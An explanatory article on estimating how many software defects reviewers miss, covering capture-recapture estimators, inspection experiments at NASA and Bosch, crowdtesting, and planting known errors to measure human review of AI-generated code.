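The formula did much better in a test with rabbits that Chao cites. Edwards and Eberhardt put 135 wild rabbits in an enclosure and set traps on 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice, which gives an estimate of 76 + 43² / 32 = 134. Methods that assumed equal detection probabilities gave 96 and 97. But a rabbit's chance of being caught on a given night was only about 6 percent. Chao recommends at least five samples and warns that the formula fails when average detection probabilities are relatively large, as they often are in reviews.

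The lower bound also holds only on average, so a single estimate can be too high by chance. Chao applied the formula to 14 data sets from an experiment by Carothers with the 420 taxis in Edinburgh. The estimates ranged from 253 to 691, and five were above the true number. The jackknife estimates ranged from 192 to 407, all below the true number.

Even on average, the formula gives a lower bound only if the reviewers are independent and about equally good. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 percent of 50 equally difficult defects and another finds 20 percent. They find 40 and 10, including 8 that both find, so 34 defects are found by only one reviewer. The adjusted Chao formula then estimates 36 missed defects, although the reviewers missed only 8. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is right in this case because it keeps the two reviewers' counts separate. With the security and calculation specialists,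 both methods estimate 78 missed defects instead of 13.5.

Small mistakes in the lists can also have a large effect on the simple Chao estimate, because its formula squares one small number and divides by another. Suppose the team in the worked case fails to notice that two reports describe the same defect. The defect is then counted as two, each with one finder, so *D* rises to 21, *f*₁ rises to 12, and *f*₂ falls to 4. The Chao estimate rises from 30 to 39, while the jackknife rises only from 27.5 to 30. Three false reports, each by one person, would instead raise the Chao estimate to about 40.

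If no defect was found by exactly two reviewers, *f*₂ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. In that case, Chao and Colwell replace *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) with *f*₁ × (*f*₁ − 1) / 2, again multiplied by (*k* − 1) / *k*. For four reviewers and 10 defects found by only one reviewer each, this gives about 34 missed defects. This result is more a sign of very little overlap between the reviewers than a usable count.

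According to *Chao's Lower Bound Estimator and the Size of the Pleiades*, Ambartsumyan and colleagues used the formula in 1970, before it had its current name, to estimate how many flare stars astronomers had not yet seen flare. Flare stars brighten suddenly from time to time, and the team estimated that 473 had not yet been seen doing so.

### Grouping defects

As with seeding, a team can account for unequal difficulty by estimating each class of defects separately. For two reviewers of the code with easy and hard defects, the average counts give the correct estimate for each class: 17.5 × 17.5 / 12.25 = 25 easy defects and 2.5 × 2.5 / 0.25 = 25 hard ones.

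However, the overlap in any single review is a whole number, and an average of 0.25 means that it is usually zero. Both reviewers find at least one of the same hard defects in only about 22 percent of reviews, so there is no estimate for the hard class in the other 78 percent.

The team must also decide which class each defect belongs to. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, classified defects by how many reviewers found them. Their "percentage filter" separates defects found by more than a chosen share of the reviewers from the rest, and their "extreme filter" separates defects found by only one reviewer from all others.

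In the worked case, the extreme filter and a percentage filter set at 40 percent would both separate the 10 defects that only one reviewer found from the 10 that more than one found. But the number of reviewers who found a defect doesn't reliably show how hard it was to find, since one reviewer may find a hard defect by luck and three others may overlook an easy one. Defects found by only one reviewer also have no overlap by definition, so the data for that class give no information about its size. Wohlin and colleagues therefore add a correction factor based on experience, so the method needs records of earlier reviews.

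### Fitting a curve to the counts

Wohlin and Runeson (1998), in *Defect Content Estimations from Review Data*, introduced two methods that make no assumptions about detection probabilities. The more accurate one in their evaluation was the detection profile method. It has four steps:

1. Count the finders of each defect.
2. Sort the defects from most finders to fewest, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
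3. Fit a falling exponential curve to the numbers of finders.
4. Extend the curve to the right. The estimated total is the last defect number at which the curve is at least 0.5.

In the worked case, the sorted counts are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, then five 2s and ten 1s. The usual way to fit the curve is to take logarithms, which turn it into a straight line, and then use ordinary linear regression. For these counts, the curve is

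number of finders = 3.84 × *e*^(−0.083 × defect number)

It is at 0.53 for defect 24 and 0.48 for defect 25, so the estimate is 24.

The curve is easy to draw and explain, but the method assumes that it keeps the same shape beyond the defects anyone has found. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, show how this can go wrong. In one of their examples, the inspectors found 13 of 15 defects, and at least two inspectors found each of the 13. Such a thorough search should give a low estimate, but the curve stays above 0.5 until about defect 28 because there are no defects with only one finder to bring it down. They suggest using a straight line in such cases. One rule they propose allows the exponential curve only if at least as many defects have one finder as two, at least as many have two as three,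 and so on. The worked case passes this test.

For the same four lists, the estimated number of missed defects is about 3 with M0, 4 with the detection profile method, 7.5 with the jackknife and 10 with the simple Chao formula. By these estimates, the reviewers together caught from 87 percent of the defects (M0) down to 67 percent (Chao). A team that requires 70 percent would pass the code under the first three methods but review it again under the Chao formula. Choosing the model that best fits the data may not make the estimate more accurate, since *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators* reports no correlation between how well inspection data met a model's assumptions and how accurate its estimates were.

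## How accurate overlap estimates have been in inspections

Researchers have tested overlap estimates on documents with a known number of defects, because a model can fit the data well and still give an inaccurate estimate. Most estimates were too low. With two or three reviewers, the typical estimate of the total was about 30 to 50 percent too low. With four or more, the better estimators had a median error of 5 to 16 percent.

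### The first trials

Eick and colleagues brought capture-recapture to design inspections at Bell Labs in 1992. Their 13 inspections found between about 15 and 200 defects each, but nobody knew how many were left, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. According to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors agreed that the documents with low estimates contained few defects. This is weak support, because inspectors who all find the same easy defects may think that little is left, and the same overlap lowers the estimate.

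Simulation avoids this problem because the researchers choose the number of defects. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing Software Designs Using Capture-Recapture Methods*, compared the jackknife with the usual maximum likelihood estimator for the Mt model, which assumes that all defects are equally hard to find. The Mt estimates were generally too low but still better than the jackknife's, which could be far too high. Sorting the defects into classes of similar difficulty improved the Mt estimates. Such results depend on the detection probabilities the researchers choose, and Briand and colleagues later found no severe overestimates by the jackknife in real inspection data.

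Wohlin and colleagues were the first to compare estimates with a known total in an experiment with people. Their reviewers looked for 38 spelling and grammar errors planted in a text, rather than defects in software. Without any grouping of errors, the estimates were too low. The percentage filter, set at 40 percent, brought them closer but left them too low, while the extreme filter made them too high. A team that didn't already know the total could not have told which filter was closer.

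In 1998, Runeson and Wohlin moved on to C programs with 16 to 35 defects. Adjusting the extreme filter with data from earlier reviews gave significantly better estimates than the Mt model alone. The Mt estimates were consistently too high this time, which they attributed to the reviewers having found nearly all the defects. An estimate can never be lower than the number of defects already found, so if reviewers have found 95 percent of them, it can be at most 5 percent too low, but it can be too high by any amount.

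### Simulated teams at NASA

Briand and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on data from two experiments that Basili and colleagues had run at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals, 12 in the first experiment and 13 in the second, read requirements documents on their own and listed the defects they found. The documents covered a cash machine, a parking garage and two pieces of satellite ground software. Each came in two slightly different versions, which Briand and colleagues counted separately, giving eight documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight people read each one.

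To study smaller teams, the researchers put together every possible team of two to six people from the readers of each document. Six readers, for example, give 15 pairs and 20 teams of three. For each of the roughly 700 teams, they calculated the estimates that it would have obtained from its members' lists. The median relative errors for small teams were:

| Estimator | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
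|---|---|---|
| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife | −52% | −28% |

The jackknife does badly with two reviewers partly because its estimate can't exceed one and a half times the number of defects found. If a pair finds a third of the defects, the estimate is at most half the true total. Of the 139 pairs, 27 had no defects in common, so several estimators gave no result for them.

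Chao's estimators for defects of unequal difficulty had median errors closer to zero, but a few of their estimates were far too high. The worst was 15 times the true number with three reviewers and about four times with four reviewers. Briand and colleagues considered a median error above 20 percent too large for practical use, and they also ruled out estimators that occasionally gave such extreme results. By these standards, no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers.

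The jackknife was the recommended estimator for four or five reviewers. With teams of at least four, the estimators that allow for unequal difficulty had median errors between 5 and 16 percent in the total number of defects. The percentage error in the number of missed defects is always larger. If four reviewers find 20 of 28 defects, an estimate of the total that is 16 percent too low implies that they missed about 3.5 defects instead of 8.

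Allowing for differences between reviewers improved the estimates much less than allowing for differences between defects. This may be because the NASA reviewers were all experienced, and Briand and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for a team that includes beginners. The number of defects had little effect once a document contained at least 12. In such documents, going from four reviewers to two harms the estimates far more than having fewer defects does.

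The 700 teams provide less evidence than 700 independent teams would, because they are different combinations of the same few people. Two teams of three that share two members will get similar estimates. Briand and colleagues therefore based their statistical tests on the eight documents, and even these were pairs of nearly identical versions.

### Planted defects in the accuracy test

Briand and colleagues knew the true defect totals only because the experimenters had put known defects back into the documents. Those in the cash machine and parking garage documents were mistakes made when the documents were first written, while those in the satellite specifications had been found later in development.

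This test used planted defects, although overlap estimates don't need them. Seeding requires planted defects to be as hard to find, on average, as real ones. A fair test of overlap estimates also requires them to vary in difficulty as much as real defects do, because this variation is the main reason the estimates are too low.

The known defects probably varied too little in difficulty, since they excluded defects that nobody had ever found, which are likely to be the hardest to find. An ordinary inspection also has such defects, so its estimates may be further below the true total than those at NASA were. The documents may also have contained more defects than the experimenters knew about. After the first experiment, Basili and colleagues noticed a few inconsistencies in the specifications and reworded some sentences before the second.

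### Correcting for past errors

If estimates are usually too low by a similar proportion, a team could correct them by multiplying by a constant. With three reviewers, the jackknife's median estimate was 72 percent of the true number of defects, so the team would divide by 0.72. Briand and colleagues tested this by correcting each document's estimates with the median error for the other documents.

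For all documents taken together, the correction seemed to work. The median error was close to zero, and with three reviewers more than half of the corrected M0 and jackknife estimates were within 20 percent of the true number. It did not work for individual documents, because the estimates for some were much further off than for others. If the estimate is 60 percent too low for one document and 10 percent too low for another, dividing both by 0.72 leaves the first 44 percent too low and makes the second 25 percent too high, a larger error than before.

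Correcting the estimates for bias also increases their spread. With two reviewers, the jackknife's median error is −52 percent, so the correction roughly doubles each estimate and therefore the differences between teams. After the correction, fewer than half of the estimates from pairs were within 20 percent of the true number of defects.

### Results from other inspections

Later studies disagree about which estimator is best. *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators* found that the jackknife did worse than the alternatives in two other inspection experiments, and that no single estimator was best. Taking the mean or median of several estimates gave the most dependable results. For the four reviewers in the previous section, whose lists gave estimates of 23, 24, 27.5 and 30, the mean is about 26. Averaging reduces the effect of one very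 inaccurate estimate, but it can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors, far more than the earlier studies, and also preferred other estimators to the jackknife, namely sample coverage estimators. These start from the share of entries on the reviewers' lists that belong to defects that more than one reviewer found. In the example with four reviewers, this share is 27 of 37 entries, or 73 percent. Dividing the 20 different defects by 0.73 gives an estimate of about 27 defects, and the estimators then add an allowance for some defects being harder to find than others.

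Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used requirements documents without planted errors. Students had written the documents for a final course project, and the documents later guided the programming. The estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second. This change fits the results from C programs, where estimates were too high once reviewers had found nearly everything. But a count of naturally occurring defects includes only those that somebody eventually found, so an estimate may look too high partly because the count is too low.

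The reviewers in the NASA experiments did not talk to one another while reading, so the results don't show how accurate the estimates are when reviewers influence each other. Rong and colleagues studied this question in 2017 in *Towards Confidence with Capture-Recapture Estimation*, an exploratory study of dependence within inspections.

A team can't detect dependence from two reviewers' lists alone, but with more reviewers it can compare the pairs. Suppose four people find 20 defects each, and five of the six pairs have about 8 defects in common while the sixth has 14. The five pairs each give an estimate of about 50 defects, and the sixth gives 29. Easy defects would increase the overlap in every pair, so a single pair that stands out suggests that those two people worked together or were trained to look for the same things. The larger overlap could also be chance, and if everyone on the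 team had the same habits, no pair would stand out.

### Asking the reviewers

A much simpler way to estimate the total is to ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested this with 30 software engineers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each engineer used a checklist to read one of three C modules, each 375 to 666 lines long with 8 to 11 defects. The module's author or another experienced developer had planted defects of the kind that testing usually finds. If a participant found a real defect that was not on the list of known defects, the researchers added it.

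After reading, each engineer wrote down the percentage of defects they thought they had found. Dividing the number of defects they found by this percentage gives an estimate of the total. A team needs only one member's estimate, since it can subtract all the defects its members found from that total to estimate how many remain.

The median relative error of zero mentioned earlier comes from this study. It is much better than the medians for pairs of reviewers at NASA, but individual errors can be large even when the median is zero. If five people estimate 2, 6, 10, 18 and 40 defects in a module that has 10, their median error is zero, although four of them are badly wrong.

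The Bosch engineers did better than that, but a quarter of their estimates were still at least 25 percent too low, and another quarter were at least 21 percent too high. One engineer, who normally worked on a different platform, thought he or she had found very few of the defects and so greatly overestimated the total.

Combining the three modules may also have helped bring the median to zero, because the estimates tended to be too high for one module and too low for another. The differences between modules were not statistically significant, but with only ten engineers for each module, the test could have detected only a large difference. The researchers also found no relationship between an engineer's experience and the accuracy of the estimate, so a team can't expect a better estimate from its most experienced member.

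One engineer's judgement seems to estimate the number of defects at least as well as the overlap between two reviewers. Half of the Bosch engineers' estimates fell between 25 percent too low and 21 percent too high, while the estimates from pairs of NASA reviewers varied more, even after correction. The comparison is rough, because the Bosch engineers read code with a checklist and the NASA reviewers read requirements without one. El Emam and colleagues did not calculate overlap estimates for their own reviews, and they recommend a direct comparison.

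A 1985 study by Selby, cited by El Emam and colleagues, gives some support for trusting code readers' own estimates. The readers estimated what share of the faults they had found, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual shares. Readers who thought they had found a larger share usually had, but the correlation doesn't show that their percentages were right. It would have been the same if every estimate had been 20 points too high.

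The main weakness of judgement is that people can change their estimates to suit their needs. A team that is behind schedule has a reason to claim it found 90 percent of the defects, and nobody can check the claim by looking at the lists. El Emam and colleagues suggest holding the people who make these estimates accountable for the quality of the document. They also propose using a reviewer's judgement as the starting point for a Bayesian capture-recapture estimate, then revising it based on the overlap.

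Combining expert judgement with data has worked well in a related problem. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) describes a model for reviews of space software requirements. Experts estimated how much factors such as time pressure affect the number of defects and the share that reviewers find, and records of past projects supplied the baseline. The model's average error was about 30 percent, compared with 77 percent for the best data-only model. The data-only models did not include capture-recapture, so the study supports using judgement but does not show that it improves overlap estimates.

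### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate is accurate enough for deciding whether to review again if it falls on the same side of the break-even point as the true number of remaining defects. Suppose a second review takes 10 hours and would find half of the remaining defects, and each defect that escapes adds 5 hours of work later. The review saves time if it finds more than two defects, so more than four must remain. An estimate of 5 when 12 remain is far too low but still leads to the right decision. If the estimate is 3 and 6 remain, the error is smaller, but the team wrongly skips the second review.

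Estimates that are consistently too low make a team's standard less strict than it appears. If the estimated total is 28 percent too low, the estimated catch rate is the true one divided by 0.72, so a team that requires 70 percent will pass any document with a true catch rate of about 50 percent or more. With two reviewers, the jackknife estimate is at most one and a half times the number of defects found. The estimated catch rate is therefore always at least two-thirds, and every document would pass a 60 percent standard without a second review.

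El Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections with two reviewers to test six estimators, scoring both the estimates and the resulting decisions about whether to review again. The 48 simulated conditions differed in how hard the defects were to find, how many were hard to find, and how able the reviewers were. Chapman's estimator, the corrected version of Lincoln-Petersen, led to the best decisions. They were relatively accurate and better than never reviewing again. El Emam and Laitenberger also report that the estimator always gives an estimate and works well when its assumptions hold.

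The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the conclusion of Briand and colleagues that two reviewers are too few. Briand and colleagues tested whether the estimated total was close to the true one, and for pairs it usually wasn't. A rough estimate can still identify a document with so many defects that it clearly needs another review. The data also differed, since one study simulated the reviewers' finds and the other used real ones.

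The Bosch study also scored decisions about whether to repeat a review, using the same baseline of never repeating one, which was close to the company's usual practice. The engineers' judgement made almost no difference at lenient standards, because most documents passed anyway. At strict standards, it was much better than the baseline and hardly ever worse.

However, it is easy to improve greatly on a poor rule. Suppose a team requires a catch rate of 95 percent, and 29 of 30 reviews fall short of it. A rule of never reviewing again would be right once, so a method that is right 29 times looks impressive by comparison. But always reviewing again would also be right 29 times, with no estimate needed. A fair test would compare an estimate with whichever fixed rule does better at the chosen standard. Estimates are most useful when documents are more evenly split between those that need another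 review and those that don't.

Walia and Carver also concluded that the estimates, although first too low and later too high, were useful for deciding whether the students' documents needed another inspection. Briand and colleagues recommend choosing an estimator by comparing the cost of an escaped defect with the cost of an unnecessary review. If an escaped defect costs much more, a team may prefer an estimator that is sometimes too high to one that is usually too low.

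### Use in industry

Bell Labs used capture-recapture on its own design inspections. El Emam and colleagues mention telecommunications projects that applied it and a German insurance company that used the detection profile method. In 1999, El Emam and Laitenberger saw growing adoption in industry. But in 2004, Petersson and colleagues concluded in their ten-year review that most of the research had evaluated estimators and that the field needed more experience applying them.

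Uptake was slow partly because few organisations had a decision for the estimate to inform. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. At AT&T, some modules did not get a second inspection even when data from the first indicated that one was warranted. A better estimate is of little use to a team that will go ahead regardless. Yet a second inspection would often have had plenty to find. They also cite a literature review in which inspections found only 57 percent of defects on average.

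Kläs and colleagues call the need for at least four reviewers the main problem with capture-recapture. Studies cited by Briand and colleagues recommend three to five people for a formal inspection, so four is not unusual. But in an experiment by Porter and colleagues, code inspections with two reviewers were about as effective as those with four. If that holds generally, the third and fourth reviewers mainly improve the estimate, and a team has to decide whether that is worth the extra reviewers' time. Modern code reviews have only one or two readers, which is too few to meet the requirement.

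The method also needs independent lists and someone to match their entries, while one reviewer can give a percentage without either. According to Kläs and colleagues, companies without enough data from past projects typically rely on expert opinion alone to plan and control their quality checks.

### Crowdtesting

In crowdtesting, many outside testers try the same program, usually a mobile app, and often report the same defects. This provides the overlap that a small inspection team lacks. The platform also routinely marks duplicates, so reports of the same defect are already matched.

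*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* used 46,434 reports from 218 tasks on one of the largest Chinese platforms, all completed between May and July 2017. The average task had 213 reports and 26 different defects. The most accurate estimator was an Mth estimator based on sample coverage. To apply it, the researchers took the reports in order of arrival and treated every eight as one reviewer. An average task therefore had about 27 "reviewers", compared with two to six in the NASA teams.

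The table shows the errors of this estimator at different points in a task:

| Reports received | Median relative error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −29% | 42 points |
| 20% | −17% | 40 points |
| 30% | −8% | 35 points |
| 50% | −4% | 19 points |
| 60% | 0% | 16 points |
| 80% | 0% | 13 points |

Early estimates were too low, as they were in inspections, and varied widely from task to task. Halfway through, the median error was 4 percent, compared with −14 percent from fitting a standard curve for the arrival of defects and −26 percent from using the median total from all tasks.

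These results are less impressive than they look, because the "true" total was the number of defects the crowd had reported by the end of the task. The estimates accurately predicted how many more defects the same kind of testers would find. A defect that none of the testers could find was missing from both the estimate and the total, so it could not count as an error. Accurate estimation also gets easier as a task goes on, since most of the defects in the final total have already been reported.

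The crowdtesting study chose a different estimator from the one usually used for inspections. A 2015 systematic review by Liu, Rong and colleagues had found that the jackknife and two of Chao's estimators were the most effective in software engineering. In crowdtesting, the jackknife was the worst of the five estimators tested, and its median estimate was 8 percent too high when 70 percent of the reports were in. The Mth model allows both testers and defects to differ, so it suits a crowd with different skills and phones better than a group of experienced NASA staff.

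The researchers also used the estimates to decide when to end a task. Before this, managers had mostly guessed, and many tasks continued long after new defects had stopped arriving. The automatic rule ended a task once the number of defects found reached the chosen share of the estimated total and the estimate had stayed the same for two groups of reports in a row. The medians for three targets were:

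| Target | Defects found by the end | Reports saved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 53% |
| 90% | 92% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% |

In the median task, the rule avoided 30 percent of the reports without missing any defect that the crowd would have found. But the share of defects found had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so some tasks ended much too early. The researchers also chose the group size by trying different sizes on samples of the same 218 tasks, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new tasks.

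Mistakenly ending a task is easier to correct than mistakenly passing a document in an inspection, because the company can open another task and collect more reports. An inspection team that wants more overlap has to find more people to read the same document.

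## Planting errors to measure what people miss in AI-generated code

Extra readers are especially hard to find for AI-generated code, because AI tools have made the amount of code grow much faster than the number of people who review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer. By April 2026, about 90 percent of changes carried the company's "created by AI" label. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

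The share of changes that at least one person reviewed therefore fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. In about half of all changes, a person approved the code without commenting.

An overlap estimate needs two independent lists of defects, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment provides no list. But if the change contains a planted error, the team knows that the reviewer missed it.

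He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before. Within one or two weeks of an AI-labelled change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature was higher by about as much. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects. A defect nobody has noticed leads to neither a reversal nor a fix. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

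### The mistakes AI systems make

A team that plants errors in AI-generated code has to decide whether to copy mistakes made by people or by AI systems. If the two kinds differ, copies of human mistakes may be easier or harder to find than the real defects.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared about 507,000 functions by human programmers with AI versions of the same functions. A function is a short piece of a program that does one job. The human versions came from almost 17,000 public projects, and three AI models each wrote their own version based on the programmer's description. The researchers then ran static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added functions in the language C, for a total of about 788,000.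 The table shows the share of functions in which the tools reported at least one problem:

| Language and type of problem | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java, defects | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, defects | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

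(The OpenAI model was an early ChatGPT for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.)

Neither people nor AI models wrote cleaner code overall, but their code had different kinds of problems. In Java, the most common finding in human code was overly complicated control flow, while the models often left in debugging output or unused parameters. Unused parameters made up 8 percent of the findings in human C code and 12, 22 and 32 percent in the three models' C code. In Python, the tools found 13,419 places in ChatGPT's code where an attacker might be able to run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code. However, the human code handled unusual conditions poorly in 13,157 places, compared with 1,539 in ChatGPT's code. In C, human code had more of the severe security problems.

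The AI versions were also about half as long. Improta and colleagues infer that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. If so, many of the models' mistakes are omissions, which a reader may overlook because there is no wrong line to notice.

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old. Improta and colleagues also tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, which they had chosen because they were especially likely to cause problems. The tools reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third, rates that are probably higher than in ordinary work. All the models wrote single functions in isolation, whereas current AI coding agents change several files at a time and test the result.

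### Common defects and hard-to-see defects

These studies count how often each kind of defect occurs. The seeding estimate also depends on how likely reviewers are to notice each kind.

Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong lines and 30 percent of omissions. If human code has four wrong lines for every omission, they catch 62 percent of its defects. If AI-generated code has as many omissions as wrong lines, they catch only 50 percent. A team that reviews AI-generated code but plants four wrong lines for every omission will measure a catch rate of 62 percent, which makes its estimate of total defects about 19 percent too low.

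The team can correct this by planting equal numbers of omissions and wrong lines. But suppose reviewers catch only 10 percent of the AI system's own omissions, which are harder to see than the planted ones because the code around them looks complete. The real catch rate is then 40 percent, while the planted errors still give 50 percent, so the estimate is 20 percent too low even though the mix is right. The team could not detect this error by counting how often AI systems leave something out.

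There is some evidence that AI-generated code is more uniform than human code. Improta and colleagues replaced all names and fixed values in the code with placeholders and measured how well a statistical model could predict the next symbol. The AI models' code was easier to predict than human code in all three languages. Uniform code might make reviewers less alert, so that real defects are harder to notice. It might also make an error planted by a person stand out, because its style differs from the surrounding code. The experiment did not involve reviewers, so it can't show whether either effect occurs. Both possibilities are still reasons to plant errors in code that the AI system wrote, and to write them in the same style.

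Static analysis is also limited as a guide to planting errors because it counts only defects that a tool can find. Many teams run such tools before anyone reads the code. If the author fixes what the tools report, the reviewer is left with the other defects, which these studies don't cover.

Some of the findings are not mistakes. Programmers often deliberately break the rule against using the internal parts of another component, and excluding that rule reduces the findings in human Python code from 429,000 to about 227,000. An unused parameter can also be harmless, or it can be the only visible sign of an omission. For example, if a function accepts a time limit but ignores it, the program may wait forever. The way the researchers obtained the code may also have affected the counts. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had to use the human programmer's parameters, while ChatGPT seems to have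 received only the description. This could explain why ChatGPT left 33,000 Python parameters unused, compared with 112,000 and 213,000 for the other two.

Sorting mistakes by kind is still useful for checking that a set of planted errors has no obvious gaps. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), cited by Improta and colleagues, classifies recurring bug patterns in model-written code. A team could compare its planted errors with these patterns, but would have to measure for itself how often its reviewers notice each kind.

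### People reviewing AI-generated code with known defects

To measure how visible defects are, researchers need people to review AI-generated code in which some of the defects are already known. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their main aim was to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in other models' answers, but they also had people review the same code. They used two sets of known bugs.

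For the first set, paid contractors planted subtle bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had just found it in a review, which created a record to check reviews against. The contractors also had access to an AI critic and were told to make sure that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't always follow this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that the person who planted a bug then compared several critiques of the code, and so could easily tell which ones included the bug.

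The second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. A contractor doing ordinary work had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were harder for people to catch than ChatGPT's own, and more severe on average. People caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, then because they lacked some relevant knowledge, such as of a particular software library, and lastly because the bugs were difficult.

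If a team had used these planted bugs to estimate how many bugs like those in the second set its reviewers had missed, the estimate would have been too high. But the second set contains only bugs that someone had already caught. ChatGPT's code presumably also had bugs that nobody caught, and counting those, the average bug might be as hard to find as the planted ones, or harder. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the planted bugs were representative.

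McAleese and colleagues also checked whether the planted bugs were recognisable as artificial, by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models had difficulty with this, which suggests that there was no simple giveaway, such as an odd choice of names. Larger models did better, but they may have detected the bug itself, so their success doesn't show that the bugs looked artificial.

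In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used tests to identify defective code, so they needed neither planted bugs nor bugs that a person had already found. They had ChatGPT solve hard competition-style programming problems many times each, and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. They became less accurate as the problems got harder, and critiques written by an AI model did not help them significantly. The defects were ChatGPT's own mistakes, including ones that people overlook. However, unlike ordinary reviewers, the contractors knew there was a defect to find.

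Knowing that AI wrote the code may also affect how people review it. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-labelled changes received about 9 percent more comments from people and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to approval or rejection. Reviewers may have read them more carefully, or there may have been more to object to. To be safe, a team that labels AI-generated changes should put the same label on those that contain planted errors.

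### A design with 40 planted errors

Suppose a team has 20 developers who each submit 44 changes a month, the average that He and colleagues found in April 2026. The team plants one error in each of 40 of the month's 880 changes. Reviewers catch 28 of the planted errors, or 70 percent, and find 140 real defects. If they also caught 70 percent of the real defects, the changes contained 140 / 0.7 = 200 real defects, and the reviewers missed 60.

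With only 40 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval is about 55 to 82 percent, which implies between 31 and 117 missed defects. Chance also affects how many real defects the reviewers find, and allowing for this widens the range slightly, to about 27 to 121.

This range assumes that the planted errors are representative. If they aren't, the estimate stays at 60 whatever the reviewers' real catch rate is:

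| Real catch rate | Real defects in total | Really missed | Estimate of missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 175 | 35 | 60 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 233 | 93 | 60 |
| 49% | 286 | 146 | 60 |

In the last row, reviewers are 70 percent as likely to catch a real defect as a planted one, and the true number missed is above the range. If the team knew this ratio, it could correct the estimate to 146, but uncertainty in the planted catch rate alone would still leave a range of 104 to 227.

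The real catch rate can be this low even if the planted errors are a perfect match. Suppose 32 percent of changes get no human review, as at the company in the study by He and colleagues, and the team plants errors only in the rest. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the defects in the changes they read, and defects are equally common in the unreviewed changes, people catch only about 48 percent of all defects. The estimate of 60 is then correct for the reviewed changes but leaves out every defect in the unreviewed ones.

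The planted errors also have to pass the same checks that real defects pass before they reach a reviewer. If the team runs tests and static analysis before each review, it should discard any planted error that these detect, because a reviewer would rarely see a real defect of that kind. If people can read an AI reviewer's comments before they review the code, the 70 percent is their catch rate with AI help. To measure what people catch unaided, the team has to hide those comments.

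Planting one error per change gives a more reliable result than planting several in the same change. Suppose the team had put four errors in each of ten changes, and reviewers either read a change closely and found all four or approved it at a glance and found none. By reading seven of the ten changes closely, they would still catch 28 of the 40 errors. But the team would have only ten independent results instead of 40, and the range would run from about 17 to 213 missed defects. Such all-or-nothing reviews may be common, since reviewers approve half of all changes without comment.

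### Copying the same model's mistakes

The most natural errors to plant are ones the same AI model made earlier in the same project. When a test or a user reveals a defect in AI-generated code, the team can keep the faulty version and later plant the defect in a similar change. These errors match the style of the model's code, and the team doesn't have to guess what kinds of mistakes the model makes. As with any past defects, the set must include some that reviewers missed at the time.

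To do this, the team has to record which model wrote each change. The company that He and colleagues studied logged in detail how much each developer used AI tools, but didn't record which model they used. Without that information, a team can't separate the mistakes of its current model from those of an older one.

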